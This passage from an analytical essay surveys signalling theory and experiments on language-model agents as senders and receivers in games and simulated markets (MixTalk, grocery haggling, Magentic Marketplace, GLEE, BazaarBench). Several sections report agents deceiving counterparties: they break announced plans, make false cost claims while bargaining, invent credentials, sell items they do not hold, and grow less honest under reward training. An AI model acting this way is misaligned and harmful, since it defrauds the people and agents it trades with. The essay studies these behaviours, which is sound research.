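But incentives don't explain Llama's behavior in the restaurant game. Its agents announced the expensive dish, ordered the cheap one and earned 2.99 each, close to the 3.00 that full cooperation yields. GPT-5.2 agents broke their announcements about as often, but they announced the cheap dish, ordered the expensive one and earned 2.00. A listener who knew only that both models break at least 97% of their announcements could not tell that one was cooperating. When there are only two options, though, knowing that an announcement is usually false is very useful, because the listener can expect the other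 option.

How often the agents broke their announcements also changed over the rounds. In the restaurant game, Claude's agents broke all their announcements in the first round but only 6% in the second. They earned about 2.00 throughout, the payoff when everyone orders the expensive dish, so they were still ordering it but had mostly stopped misdescribing their orders. GPT-5.2's rate fell from 97% to 5% over the ten rounds of the shared-pool game, but rose from 10% to about 33% in the volunteering game.

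This is a serious problem for any receiver that classifies senders by type. The car-seller calculation assumed that a fixed share h of sellers tell the truth. For Claude Opus 4.6, the corresponding share of kept announcements could be 0, 0.94 or 1, depending on the game and the round. A sender's reputation in one setting is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave in another, even if the same model writes the messages.

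Where models broke their word most often, they had usually written in their private plans that they would. They had done so in more than 90% of these cases for GPT-5.2 and Llama in the restaurant, and for Llama in the bar game. The models wrote these plans on request, and the prompt asked separately what the agent would do and what it would say, which may have suggested that the two could differ. In the companion study, *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), the researchers chose the announcements for the models. This lets them compare models under identical conditions, but abandoning an announcement that someone else chose is hardly the same as lying.

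### Do announcements bind?

Shi and colleagues also mixed models within a group. A single Llama agent dining with four GPT-5.2 agents earned 0.82 per round, while the GPT agents earned 2.37. With four Claude agents, Llama earned 0.02 and the Claude agents earned 2.62. Llama did worse when it spoke last, after hearing everyone else. Shi and colleagues infer that Llama treats announcements as commitments, while GPT and Claude treat them as cheap talk.

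The payoffs alone can't establish this. An agent that cared only about its own payoff would order the expensive dish whether or not it believed the others, so a cheap order may reflect a willingness to cooperate rather than misplaced trust. When Llama agents dined only with each other, they also didn't seem to believe announcements, since they heard one another announce expensive dishes and still ordered cheap ones. When two Llama agents dined with three GPT-5.2 agents, the gap reversed, and Llama earned 2.85 more.

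When Claude and GPT-5.2 played each other, both announced cheap dishes in the first round and ordered expensive ones about 90% of the time. By the fourth round they were announcing the expensive dishes truthfully, and the trust scores they gave each other had risen from about 1.3 to about 4 out of 5. Their payoffs stayed at 2.00 throughout, because believing the announcement didn't change what either of them ordered.

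## Mixed evidence in hiring, insurance and used-car listings

A used-car buyer can check the title and the service record but not the seller's statement that the last owner drove gently. Job applications and insurance claims also mix statements that can be checked with statements that can't, and checking takes time or money. The receiver therefore has to decide which statements to check as well as which to believe.

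### Which claim to check

*On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004) studies a listener who can check only one of two facts. To put one of its examples in terms of cars, suppose the engine and the body each have a grade from 1 to 5, and all 25 combinations are equally likely. The buyer wants the car only if the two grades add up to at least 7, which is true of ten combinations. The seller knows both grades and wants a sale regardless. The buyer can inspect one part for free before deciding.

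A buyer who ignores the seller and always inspects the engine should buy if its grade is 4 or 5. With this rule, the buyer makes the wrong choice for six of the 25 combinations, buying three bad cars and refusing three good ones.

The buyer does better by telling the seller "show me a 5". The seller names a part, the buyer inspects it, and the sale goes through only if the grade is 5. The buyer now makes five mistakes. It accepts the two bad cars that combine a 5 with a 1, and it refuses the three good cars that have no 5.

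The seller shows the buyer whichever part it most wants inspected, so the buyer raises its standard. A 4 was good enough when the buyer picked the part, because three in five such cars are worth buying. When the seller picks it, a 4 means that the other part isn't a 5 either, and only half of those cars are worth buying.

No other rule makes fewer than five mistakes. Suppose one car scores 4 for both engine and body and is worth buying, while a second, with an engine of 4 and a body of 2, and a third, with an engine of 1 and a body of 4, are not. If the buyer accepts the first car after inspecting the engine, the owner of the second can make the same claims and pass the same inspection. If the buyer inspects the body instead, the owner of the third can do this. Any rule therefore makes at least one mistake, on average, across these three cars. The 25 combinations contain five such trios with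 no car in common, so the minimum is five mistakes.

### Checking at random

Sometimes the buyer shouldn't let the seller know which claim it will check. Suppose a car has three features, each equally likely to be good or bad, and the buyer wants at least two good ones. The buyer asks the seller to name two good features, then inspects one of them at random. Every car worth buying passes. A car with only one good feature passes half the time, and three of the eight possible combinations have only one, so the buyer is wrong about 19% of the time (1.5 cases in 8). Glazer and Rubinstein show that the best rule without randomness is wrong 25% of the time.

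When a seller always wants a yes, talk alone can't sway a yes-or-no decision. *Checking Cheap Talk* (Ball and Gao, 2025) explains that the seller's words still matter here because they change which feature the buyer inspects. In the paper's equilibria, the seller names the product's best few features, and the buyer inspects one of those at random and buys if it is good. The seller can gain by steering the buyer towards the product's strengths, yet the buyer never does worse than if it had chosen at random from all the features.

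A single check can reveal even more when the receiver only estimates each attribute and makes no yes-or-no decision. *Strategic Communication with Minimal Verification* (Carroll and Egorov, 2019) shows that one randomised check can lead the sender to reveal everything if the sender's payoff is submodular. Roughly, this means that the sender gains no more from raising the receiver's opinion of one attribute when the receiver already thinks highly of the others than when it does not.

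For example, suppose the buyer pays separately for the engine and the body, in thousands of dollars, and the seller claims they are worth 3 and 1. The buyer inspects one part, chosen with probability proportional to its claimed value, so it inspects the engine three times in four. If the claim about that part is false, the buyer pays what the part is really worth and nothing for the other. A seller whose parts are really worth 1 each would get 4 when the buyer inspects the body and 1 when it inspects the engine, an average of 1.75, compared with 2 for telling the truth. No other lie beats honesty either, but the buyer must be able to check any part the seller describes.

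### What a buyer gains by committing in advance

Glazer and Rubinstein prove that their best rule is also an equilibrium, so a buyer who announces "show me a 5" has no reason to abandon the rule after hearing from the seller, even without having promised to follow it. If sellers with a 5 name that part and the rest name one at random, a car whose seller names a 5 is worth buying 78% of the time, and a car whose seller names a 4 only half the time. *Communicating with Anecdotes* (2022) lists later models with the same result, and in all of them the sender cares only about persuading.

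Announcing the rule can still help, because the game also has worse equilibria. In one, sellers name parts at random regardless of the grades, so the buyer learns nothing from their choices and makes six mistakes instead of five.

Burdea, Montero and Sefton (2020), in *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information*, had people play a version with grades from 1 to 9 and no way to commit. The best rule was to accept only if the checked grade was at least 7. Receivers were inconsistent about which grade they checked, often missed the sender's stronger one, and earned less than they would have by following the rule. Against the senders they actually faced, they would have done best by following a version of that rule and also believing senders who admitted that they should be refused. Receivers earned about as much when the sender chose which grade to reveal as when they chose which grade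 to check.

Commitment is worth more when checks cost something. In the earlier example, the car is good with probability 0.3, worth 100 if good and priced at 50. Assume that an inspection costs the buyer 5 and shows whether the car is good, and that a seller gains 1 from a sale but loses 1 if the inspection exposes a lie. If the buyer inspects half of the cars that sellers call good, owners of bad cars gain nothing on average by lying. A buyer who commits to that rate can therefore expect honest claims, and earns 0.3 × (50 − 2.5) = 14.25.

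A buyer who can't commit to inspecting would stop once every claim was true, and then sellers would start lying again. In equilibrium, one claim in ten is false, which is just enough to justify paying 5 for a chance to avoid a loss of 50. The buyer still inspects half the claims but earns only 13.3.

Errors in the evidence can also make commitment valuable. *The Importance of Commitment Power in Games with Imperfect Evidence* (Silva, 2020) shows that the earlier results depend on perfectly accurate evidence. *The (No) Value of Commitment* (Hancart, 2025) gives an example in which evidence is accurate but senders want different things. In that example, the receiver gains by promising a moderate response to a sender who reveals unfavourable evidence, although it would prefer a harsher response once it has seen that evidence. For instance, an employer might promise to interview applicants who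 admit a gap in their experience, and be tempted to reject them once they do.

In *The Cherry-Picking Trap* (2026), a responder sometimes has to answer a proposal without information about it. If the responder would otherwise accept some of these uninformed proposals, it does better by committing to reject them all, because the proposer then makes moderate proposals more often. In some of the paper's examples, the proposer is better off too.

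### How MixTalk works

Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein built a game called MixTalk to test language models on this mixture of checkable and uncheckable claims. The sender knows a list of attributes, each a whole number from 0 to 4, and the receiver has to estimate all of them. The small version has 12 attributes and the large one 24. In both, the receiver can use tools to check half of the attributes but not the rest.

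The same game appears in three settings. In the used-car version, the receiver can check the car's title and whether the service record is complete, but not how comfortable the ride is or how gently the owner drove. An employer can check a job applicant's coding test score but not their teamwork. An insurer can check whether a patient's clinical documents are complete but not how urgent the treatment is.

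The sender chooses which attributes to make claims about and what values to state, and adds a short statement in ordinary prose. Each claim subtracts from the sender's payoff. The sender gains if the receiver estimates some attributes correctly and others highly. The receiver knows which attributes are which, and how they are related, so a good service record may be evidence of a reliable car.

After reading the message, the receiver can use between two and four tools in the small version and between three and eight in the large one. Each tool has a price, and some are noisy. The receiver's payoff is

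accuracy − 2 × (total price of tools used) / (5 × number of checks allowed)

Accuracy runs from 0 to 1 and gives more weight to more important attributes. If an exact tool contradicts any of the sender's claims, the sender's persuasion score falls to zero and the receiver's accuracy is set to 1.

A check is worth its price if it raises accuracy by more than the price lowers the payoff. For a receiver allowed four checks, using a tool with a price of 1 lowers the payoff by 0.1. Suppose the receiver's estimate of an average attribute in the small version is off by one grade. If the sender wants a high estimate of that attribute, errors count in proportion to their size, so correcting this one raises accuracy by ¼ × 1/12, or about 0.02, which justifies a price of only 0.2. If the sender wants a correct estimate, any error counts in full, so correcting it raises accuracy by 1/12, or about 0.08,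 which justifies a price of about 0.8.

Catching a lie adds more, 0.17 for a receiver whose accuracy would otherwise be 0.83, so a one-in-four chance of catching one is worth about 0.04. A tool at the top price of 5 lowers the payoff by 0.5, which is more than either benefit. A good receiver therefore uses low-priced tools on claims that are likely to be false or that bear on several other attributes.

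GPT-5-mini, GPT-4.1-mini, Grok-4.1-Fast, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Gemini-3-Flash each played both sender and receiver. At each size, Mahmud and colleagues paired every sender with every receiver, including itself, for 90 episodes per pair and 2,250 in total. They varied the costs, tools and incentives across five designs for each size, and combined each design with all three stories.

### Skepticism, paranoia and spending

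Mahmud and colleagues measured three kinds of distrust, weighting the attributes by importance:

- Skepticism is how far the receiver disbelieves the sender's claims, whether or not they are true.
- Paranoia is how far it disbelieves claims that are true.
- Pessimism is how far it marks down the attributes that the sender left out, compared with their average before any message.

These are the receivers' results in the small version, averaged over all five senders:

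| Receiver | Accuracy | Spending on checks | Payoff | Skepticism | Paranoia | Pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 0.86 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.83 | 1.03 | −0.20 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

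Mahmud and colleagues call the spending column "frugality", although a higher number means the receiver spent more. In every row, accuracy minus this number equals the payoff, to within rounding.

GPT-4.1-mini scored −0.20 because its checks reduced its score by 1.03, when even perfect accuracy would have added only 1. Its estimates were about as accurate as the other models', so gullibility doesn't explain the low score. A receiver who made no checks and guessed at random would have scored at least 0, because accuracy can't be negative. Checking so much was therefore a mistake under any theory of how senders behave.

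In the large version, GPT-4.1-mini was again about as accurate as the others, at 0.75 compared with 0.76 or 0.77. It spent 0.74 and earned 0.02. The other four earned between 0.40 and 0.57, with Gemini slightly ahead of GPT-5-mini.

GPT-4.1-mini may have needed extra checks to make up for excessive trust, so its equal accuracy doesn't show that it read the claims equally well. In the small version, it bought more than twice as much checking as any other model. It had the lowest paranoia score and tied for the lowest skepticism score. If the accuracy figures include the perfect score awarded for exposing a lie, that bonus could also have helped it, since a receiver who checks more will catch more lies. An experimenter could test how easily a message fools the model by fixing the number of checks, or removing them, and comparing the estimates again.

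The three measures of distrust don't resolve that question either, because none of them isolates belief in false claims. Skepticism combines justified and unjustified disbelief, so a receiver could score 0.5 by rejecting either the false half or the true half of a sender's claims. Paranoia counts only unwarranted suspicion, not misplaced trust. GPT-5-mini was the most paranoid of the five and still had the highest average payoff in the small version, so its unwarranted suspicion can't have reduced that payoff much.

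Some suspicion was warranted, because Grok and Kimi made many false claims as senders, about both checkable and uncheckable attributes. GPT-4.1-mini made no measurable false claims of either kind, yet earned 0.47 as a sender in the small version, not far below Kimi's 0.53, the best result. How much a receiver should have doubted a claim therefore depended on which model made it. The instructions also told receivers that the sender's prose might be strategic, and listed the attributes the sender wanted them to overrate. An agent reading an ordinary car listing gets no such warning, so the same models may be less skeptical in use than these scores suggest.

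### Do good senders make bad receivers?

Mahmud and colleagues conclude that models that are better senders tend to be worse receivers. Kimi did well as a sender and poorly as a receiver, and Gemini did the opposite. They rated the models with the Bradley–Terry method, which estimates strength from who beats whom. But five models are too few to establish a trade-off. The correlation between the two ratings is −0.92 across four of the models, and 0.06 when the fifth, GPT-4.1-mini, is included, because it was weak in both roles.

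The best receiver can also depend on the sender. In the small version, Kimi was the best sender against Gemini and Gemini was the best receiver against Kimi, so neither side would have gained by switching models. The large version had no such pair. At both sizes, GPT-5-mini did best when each receiver was judged against the sender that was hardest on it.

The rankings changed little from story to story, as we would expect if the models were responding to the incentives. Some scores did vary, though. As a receiver in the small version, Kimi earned 0.48 in recruitment, 0.33 in insurance and 0.28 in used cars. In the large version it earned 0.36, 0.42 and 0.44, which reversed the order. If Kimi were simply too trusting of car sellers, its used-car score should have been low in both versions.

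### How bad is a missing attribute?

Receivers barely lowered their estimates of attributes that senders left out. Pessimism, which measures this markdown, ranged from 0.03 to 0.10 in the small version. In the large version, where senders omitted at least half of the attributes by weight, it was within 0.02 of zero for Gemini, Kimi and GPT-4.1-mini. If pessimism is measured from 0 to 1, as the attributes are, a score of 0.10 means the receiver lowered its estimate by less than half a grade.

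Claims are costly in MixTalk, so a buyer who expects unraveling and assumes the worst about anything missing would be too harsh. If every seller has proof, showing it costs c, and quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, silent sellers have an average quality of c. The correct pessimism is therefore 0.5 − c, the drop from the overall average of 0.5.

The senders' spending gives a rough estimate of c. In the small version, Grok made claims about nearly all the attributes and spent 0.17 on them, or about 0.015 per claim. Raising the receiver's estimate of an average attribute from 0 to 4 would have gained it at most 1/12, or 0.083. A claim therefore cost a little under a fifth of the maximum gain, so silence should be worth about 0.18 and pessimism should be about 0.32.

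That figure applies only to attributes the sender can prove and wants the receiver to rate highly. If half of the attributes are provable and silence about the rest carries no information, average pessimism should be about 0.16. If the sender also wants the receiver to estimate half of the provable ones accurately, the average should be about 0.08, because leaving those out is no sign that they are bad. The models' scores could therefore be far too low or about right, depending on how each design divides the attributes among these types.

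The receiver's best response also depends on why these senders left things out. Gemini and GPT-4.1-mini omitted about half of the attributes by weight even in the small version. GPT-4.1-mini told no lies, and Gemini wrote very little to support its claims. If such senders leave out good and bad attributes alike, the receiver should barely mark down the missing ones. A best-response benchmark would require the average true value of the attributes each sender omitted, which is in the tournament logs but not in the published averages.

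### Cheap talk, mixed evidence and disclosure

Mahmud and colleagues also varied how much the receiver could verify, with Grok as the sender and GPT-5-mini as the receiver. In the cheap-talk variant, they removed the tools and the cost of making claims. In the disclosure variant, the receiver saw the true value of every attribute the sender chose to mention.

Grok's false claims increased sharply under cheap talk. Under disclosure it told few lies, but it revealed favourable attributes and left out unfavourable ones. GPT-5-mini's estimates were most accurate under disclosure, less so with mixed evidence and least accurate under cheap talk. The theory of verifiable messages predicts all of these results.

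GPT-5-mini became more pessimistic about missing attributes as claims became harder to verify, when it should have become less pessimistic. Silence should count most heavily against the sender under disclosure, where claims can be verified, because of unraveling, whereas a receiver who expects babbling should stay at its prior.

This is stronger evidence of a missed inference than the low average scores, because it doesn't depend on estimating the cost of a claim. Jin and colleagues found a similar error in people, who were not skeptical enough when a sender withheld a number. The disclosure variant is also closer to a standard disclosure game than the other language-model experiments described so far. But it tested only one pair of models, and the receiver may have marked down everything, including what was missing, because Grok's messages under cheap talk were generally dishonest.

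### Advice distilled from the tournament

Mahmud and colleagues then tried to improve Grok as a receiver without retraining it. For each episode, they identified the receiver that had earned the most, favouring episodes in which the sender had also done well. They measured how often these receivers checked an attribute after the sender made a claim about it, and how much of the checking budget they used. They added these statistics to Grok's instructions and capped its checking budget at 1.25 times those receivers' average use.

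In the large version, Grok's spending on checks fell by 18.7% and its payoff rose by 6.5%, from 0.50 to about 0.53. In the small version, the payoff rose by only 0.8%. Mahmud and colleagues report that the savings didn't reduce accuracy. Based on the published averages, though, the savings in the large version should have raised the payoff by about 0.05. It rose by only about 0.03, so accuracy may have fallen slightly.

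The advice made Grok check less, but the experiment gives no evidence that Grok became better at telling true claims from false ones. The senders had also written their messages before Grok changed its checking, so the test leaves out how an announced rule changes what senders choose to say, which is the effect that makes commitment valuable. A sender who knew that Grok would check less could lie more often.

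### Regret against the best of five

The main measure of error in MixTalk is regret, the gap between a receiver's payoff and the highest payoff any of the five receivers earned with the same sender in the same episode. Mahmud and colleagues average this gap over episodes for each sender and report the average for the sender against whom the receiver did worst. Averaged over the two sizes, regret was 0.19 for GPT-5-mini, 0.20 for Gemini, 0.27 for Grok, 0.36 for Kimi and 0.86 for GPT-4.1-mini.

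Regret is measured against the best receiver observed, because Mahmud and colleagues judged a true best response impossible to compute when messages are open-ended and the receiver can check claims in several steps. This benchmark can be too demanding, because the best receiver in each episode is chosen with hindsight. If all five receivers were equally good and their payoffs in an episode differed only by luck, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest payoff would on average be 0.12 above the mean. Every receiver would then have an average regret of about 0.12, even if it made no avoidable mistakes. Reporting only the result for the worst sender raises the figure further.

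The regret score can also be too lenient. If all five models overlook what an omission implies, the error doesn't show up as regret, because the winning model made it too. A low score shows only that a model did about as well as the other four, which may share its weaknesses.

A partial remedy would be to compute what a receiver should infer from each sender's record, much as Hasani Balyani and colleagues did with their decoder. A researcher could use one set of episodes to count how often each sender's claimed 4 was really a 4 and to find what the omitted attributes were worth, then score the receivers' estimates on another set. This would ignore the prose statements and any skill in choosing what to check, but it would directly measure credulity as how far each estimate exceeded what that sender's past claims justified.

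## Buyers and sellers in simulated markets

A receiver in MixTalk only estimates attributes and pays for checks, but a buyer in a market must also agree on a price and can walk away. Researchers can therefore compare how trusting a model seems with how much money it makes.

### Haggling over groceries

In the grocery experiment by Miceli-Barone and colleagues, the buyer should never pay more than the product costs elsewhere, and the seller should never accept less than it could get elsewhere. These outside prices are their limits. For a kilogram of rice, the seller's limit is equally likely to fall anywhere from $1.20 to $2.10, and the buyer's anywhere from $2.10 to $3.00. Both sides can therefore always gain from a deal, and the price determines how they split the gap between their limits, known as the gains from trade.

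In each round, both sides submit an offer and a short message at the same time. If the buyer's offer is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint. If six rounds pass without a deal, both earn nothing.

A statement about one's own limit is cheap talk. A seller can say "I can't go below $2.30" without penalty and still accept $2.00 in the next round, and the buyer can't see the seller's real limit. Every seller wants the buyer to think its limit is high, whatever it really is, so the statement deserves no more weight than the car seller's praise. The seller does have to honour the offer that comes with the statement if the buyer matches it, so an offer to sell at $2.30 shows that the seller will accept $2.30, but not that it would refuse less.

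In one trial, a seller run on Claude Opus 4.7 said that $1.50 barely covered the cost of making a loaf of bread, and later that it couldn't go below $2.30. Its actual minimum was $1.32. The buyer, whose maximum was $2.64, paid $2.30 and got about a quarter of the gains from the trade.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues varied who knew the buyer's and seller's limits. Either both sides knew both limits, only the seller did, only the buyer did, or each side knew only its own. A side that didn't know the other's limit still knew the range it came from. Each of five models bargained with a copy of itself 80 times in each of the four conditions, for 320 trials per model.

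The judge, GPT-5.2, was also one of the five players. On its honesty scale, 0 means outright lies, 1 means misleading claims and 2 means withholding facts without misleading. When only one side knew both limits, that side's honesty averaged between 1.01 and 1.26. The uninformed side's credulity averaged between 2.25 and 2.69, above the neutral score of 2. Credulity was lower when neither side knew the other's limit, with nine of the ten averages below 2.

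### High credulity and good prices

Bargaining theory predicts that a side with more information will take most of the gains. The opposite happened with every model:

| Model | Uninformed buyer: credulity | Uninformed buyer: share of gains | Uninformed seller: credulity | Uninformed seller: share of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.58 | 70% | 2.59 | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.28 | 69% | 2.61 | 64% |
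| GPT-5.2 | 2.25 | 66% | 2.35 | 62% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.31 | 59% | 2.51 | 67% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2.48 | 58% | 2.69 | 64% |

The credulity rating barely predicts a side's share of the gains. The correlation across the ten pairs of figures in the table is 0.14, so more credulous sides did, if anything, slightly better.

Knowing the other side's limit made the models worse off. As a seller, Sonnet 4.6 earned 47% of the gains when neither side knew the other's limit, but only 29% when it knew the buyer's. All five models did worse with this knowledge, in both roles. A seller can always bargain as if it didn't know the buyer's limit, so knowing it should not lower the seller's payoff unless the buyer also changes its behaviour. The buyer's instructions did not say that the seller knew the buyer's limit. The mistake therefore seems to be the informed side's, which the judge never rated for credulity.

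Miceli-Barone and colleagues offer two explanations. In the first, the uninformed side opens with an extreme offer and the informed side concedes towards it. In the second, the uninformed side believes misleading claims and makes concessions. The second explanation can't account for the results, because those concessions would have reduced the uninformed side's share.

Knowing the other side's limit could hurt a trader by changing the opening offers, even if neither side believed the other's messages. Suppose a rice seller will accept no less than $1.65 and a buyer will pay no more than $2.55. A buyer who doesn't know the seller's limit might open at $1.20, the lowest it could be. A seller who knows the buyer's limit has no reason to ask for more than $2.55. If they meet halfway, the price is about $1.88 and the buyer gets 75% of the gains. If neither knows the other's limit, they might open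 at $1.20 and $3.00, and if both know, they open at $1.65 and $2.55. In both cases the halfway price is $2.10, which splits the gains equally. This explanation matches the direction of the results in all four conditions, though the real splits were less lopsided. An experimenter could test it by fixing the opening offers or removing the messages.

A buyer can also be rated as trusting without believing the seller. The judge's instructions assign a 3 to a buyer who tends to trust the seller and doesn't question its claims. A buyer who politely lets a false claim pass but keeps bidding low fits that description. A better test would ask the buyer to estimate the seller's limit before and after each message. For rice, the estimate should start at $1.65, and an unsupported statement about the limit should not change it.

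### Training for profit

Miceli-Barone and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more frequent. The reward was the model's own share of the gains. They used two training algorithms, called GRPO and CISPO, and tested each trained seller against an untrained buyer who didn't know the seller's limit:

| Change after training the seller | GRPO | CISPO |
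|---|---|---|
| Price, as a share of the gains | +0.35 | +0.47 |
| Seller's honesty rating | −0.44 | −0.72 |
| Buyer's credulity rating | +0.46 | +0.02 |
| Buyer's payoff, as a share of the gains | −0.51 | −0.66 |

The buyer lost more to the CISPO seller, but its credulity rating hardly changed. The rating also did not track the payoff when the buyer was trained instead. Where neither side knew the other's limit, the GRPO buyer's credulity rating rose by 0.11 while its payoff rose by 14% of the gains. In the condition it trained on, where it knew the seller's limit, its honesty rating fell by 0.35.

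On average, the CISPO seller's price was slightly above the buyer's limit. Paying more than the limit is a mistake whatever the buyer believes about the seller, because the buyer can get the same product elsewhere for less. The messages don't explain the overpayment. In one example, after CISPO had trained a single model to play both roles, a bag of salt sold for $6.50 to a buyer with a limit of $6.17, although both sides had said little except that they wanted a fair price. A rule against bidding above the limit would have prevented this loss without requiring the buyer to judge the seller's honesty.

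### False credentials

Shopping agents usually choose between sellers as well as haggle. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which customers' agents search for restaurants or building contractors, question the businesses' agents and pay for an order. A customer benefits only if the order includes every requested item and amenity, and benefits more if the price is low.

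Some businesses put false claims in their descriptions, including invented awards and certificates, made-up reviews and customer numbers, and warnings of food poisoning at rival restaurants. The customer's agent should give a claimed award no weight, because any restaurant can claim one, and even a real award would not add a missing dish to the menu or lower the price.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by the dishonest business's claims. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also resisted them, typically paying that business less than once out of a possible three times. GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B paid it more often when it made such claims, and the last two were especially susceptible to invented credentials and reviews. Qwen3-14B made few payments of any kind, so its low figures are not evidence of good judgement. Bansal and colleagues report how many payments the dishonest business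 received but not how much its customers lost. Customers who believed the claims may have lost nothing if the business's food and prices were as good as its rivals'.

Every model strongly favoured the first proposal it received, accepting it 60% to 100% of the time. This habit could harm customers more than believing false claims. Sonnet 4.5 ignored all the false claims but in some conditions took the first proposal every time. Competition can protect a naive buyer when a rival wants to correct a false claim, but only if the buyer waits to hear from the rival.

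### A repeated sale with a known break-even point

A buyer's excess trust is easier to identify when the experimenter sets the odds. *GLEE* (Shapira, Madmon and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which a seller offers a new product in each of 20 rounds. The seller knows whether the product is good, sends a message and earns the same from any sale. The buyer sees only the message and the history of earlier rounds.

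If a good product is worth v times its price and a bad one is worth nothing, the buyer should buy only if the chance that it is good is at least 1/v. The used car has v = 2 and a break-even point of 50%. Shapira and colleagues used values of v from 1.2 to 4, so the break-even point ranged from 83% down to 25%. Let p be the share of products that are good, and suppose the seller recommends all of those and a share q of the bad ones. A buyer who knows this should follow the recommendation as long as

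q ≤ (v − 1) × p / (1 − p)

For the car this gives 3/7, as before. In a single round the only equilibrium is babbling, where the seller's messages carry no information and the buyer ignores them, but over 20 rounds a seller may have a reputation to protect.

Galat and Rizoiu (2026), in *How Far Can an Agent Push?*, entered four automated sellers in a competition based on this game. The sellers recommended every good product and a randomly assigned share of the bad ones (0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%). The buyers made two opposite errors.

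In some games, good products were so common or so valuable that a buyer who knew the odds should have followed every recommendation, even from a seller who recommended everything. Buyers bought 61% of the time from honest sellers and 81% of the time from sellers who recommended everything, so they turned down about a fifth of the offers worth taking. In other games, a seller who recommended everything gave the buyer no reason to buy. If half the products were good, for example, sales should have fallen from 50% with an honest seller to zero. On average, sales in these games fell by only 7 percentage points.

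Some of this may have been sensible, because buyers had to learn how each seller behaved, and refusing to buy for a few rounds can push a seller towards honesty. Buyers did learn something over the course of a game, as their purchases from sellers who recommended everything fell by 12 percentage points more than their purchases from honest sellers. But the buyers included both people and AI agents of various designs, so the results don't show how a particular language model behaves.

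A buyer can benefit from remembering which sellers have been dishonest. *Game-Theoretic Solvers with Bayesian Opponent Modeling and Moral Rhetoric Framing for GLEE* (Arnold, 2026) describes a buyer agent in the same competition that occasionally gave distrusted sellers another chance. Over 102 games, only 4.2% of the products it bought on these occasions were good, compared with 76.3% of those it bought from trusted sellers. A rate of 4.2% is below the break-even point for every value of v that Shapira and colleagues used. A rate of 76.3% is high enough when v is 2 but too low when v is 1.25, where the buyer needs 80%. So buying even from a seller with a good record can lose money if the product is worth little more than its price.

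When Arnold's agent played the seller, buyers accepted between 60% and 74% of its false recommendations, depending on the moral values its message appealed to. These figures overstate the buyers' credulity because the agent stopped bluffing after three refusals in a row, so its false recommendations went mainly to buyers who were still accepting its offers. Buyers accepted its recommendations overall less often than its false ones.

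Free text seems to make the buyer's task harder. In the original experiments by Shapira and colleagues, 13 older language models played the game with either a yes-or-no signal or a written message. Among buyers who stayed for all 20 rounds and whose valuation the seller knew, those who received written messages bought about 14 percentage points fewer of the good products and turned down 13 points fewer of the bad ones than those who received yes-or-no signals. They were worse at telling the two apart, though the sellers may also have been less honest when they could write freely. Galat and Rizoiu kept the sellers' honesty fixed and varied only the wording. A plain "Yes" or "No" sold about as well as a standard sentence, and persuasive rhetoric did no better.

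### Goods that don't match the listing

Sellers in a second-hand market can falsely claim to have an item. *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) simulated such a market with 100 agents that bought and sold for their users. After 30 simulated days, the researchers gave one of five models control of 20 agents for another week and checked its sellers' promises against the platform's records.

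The ordinary instructions told agents to list only what they owned and to describe it truthfully, but 15.4% of the tested sellers' agreed deals still ended in a recorded sale of an item that was unavailable or in worse condition than stated. When Wang and colleagues told the agents to exploit other traders, the share rose to 33.4%. GPT-5.4's share rose from 13.9% to 55.5%, while GPT-5.5's rose only from 13.1% to 16.2%.

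A buyer who expects some bad deals needs a larger gain from the good ones. If the buyer loses the whole price in a bad deal, they need to gain an average of at least 18% of the price on good deals to break even when 15.4% of deals fail. This minimum rises to 50% at a failure rate of 33.4%, and to 125% at GPT-5.4's rate of 55.5%. Some failures under ordinary instructions came from sellers promising one item to several people, perhaps through carelessness, but the seller's motive doesn't change the buyer's calculation.

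Cheating was profitable because the platform recorded these sales as complete. The tested agents earned an average of $20 a week under ordinary instructions and $33 under instructions to exploit others. Most of the increase came from items the sellers had never held. Wang and colleagues recalculated the earnings assuming that every buyer who inspected an item discovered the problem and refused the item. Earnings fell to $17.65 under ordinary instructions and $18.18 under instructions to exploit others, so reliable inspection would have removed almost all the profit from cheating.

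The simulated buyers may not have had that protection. Their inspection tool returned a quality value stored with the listing, which could differ from the inventory record. Buyers of shipped goods couldn't inspect them at all. Accepting a bad item is therefore weak evidence that a buyer was too trusting.

Sellers also made claims about their reputations that the platform's records didn't support. Wang and colleagues found no case in which another agent acted on these claims. This may reflect healthy skepticism, but a claim can influence a buyer without prompting a response that the researchers would count.

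### Ratings and staked guarantees

A marketplace can try to keep sellers honest by publishing ratings, or by making them back their claims with a financial guarantee. Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, compared ratings alone with ratings plus guarantees. In their simulation, ten sellers and ten buyers, all run on GPT-4o, traded for ten rounds.

A high-quality product costs the seller $4 to make, sells for $8 and is worth $12 to the buyer. A low-quality one costs $2 and is worth $4. A seller who passes off a low-quality product as high-quality earns $6 instead of $4, and the buyer loses $4 instead of gaining $4. Buying is therefore worthwhile if at least half of the products advertised as high-quality really are.

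The guarantee, which Lei and colleagues call a warrant, lets a seller stake $8 on such a claim. A buyer who receives a worse product than claimed can pay $1 to challenge the claim and collect the stake, which leaves the dishonest seller with a net loss of $2.

| Average per run | Ratings only | Ratings and guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine high-quality products sold | 216 | 365 |
| Low-quality products sold as high-quality | 46 | 14 |
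| Share of high-quality claims that were true | 83% | 96% |
| Buyers' total gain | $776 | $1,485 |
| Sellers' total profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |

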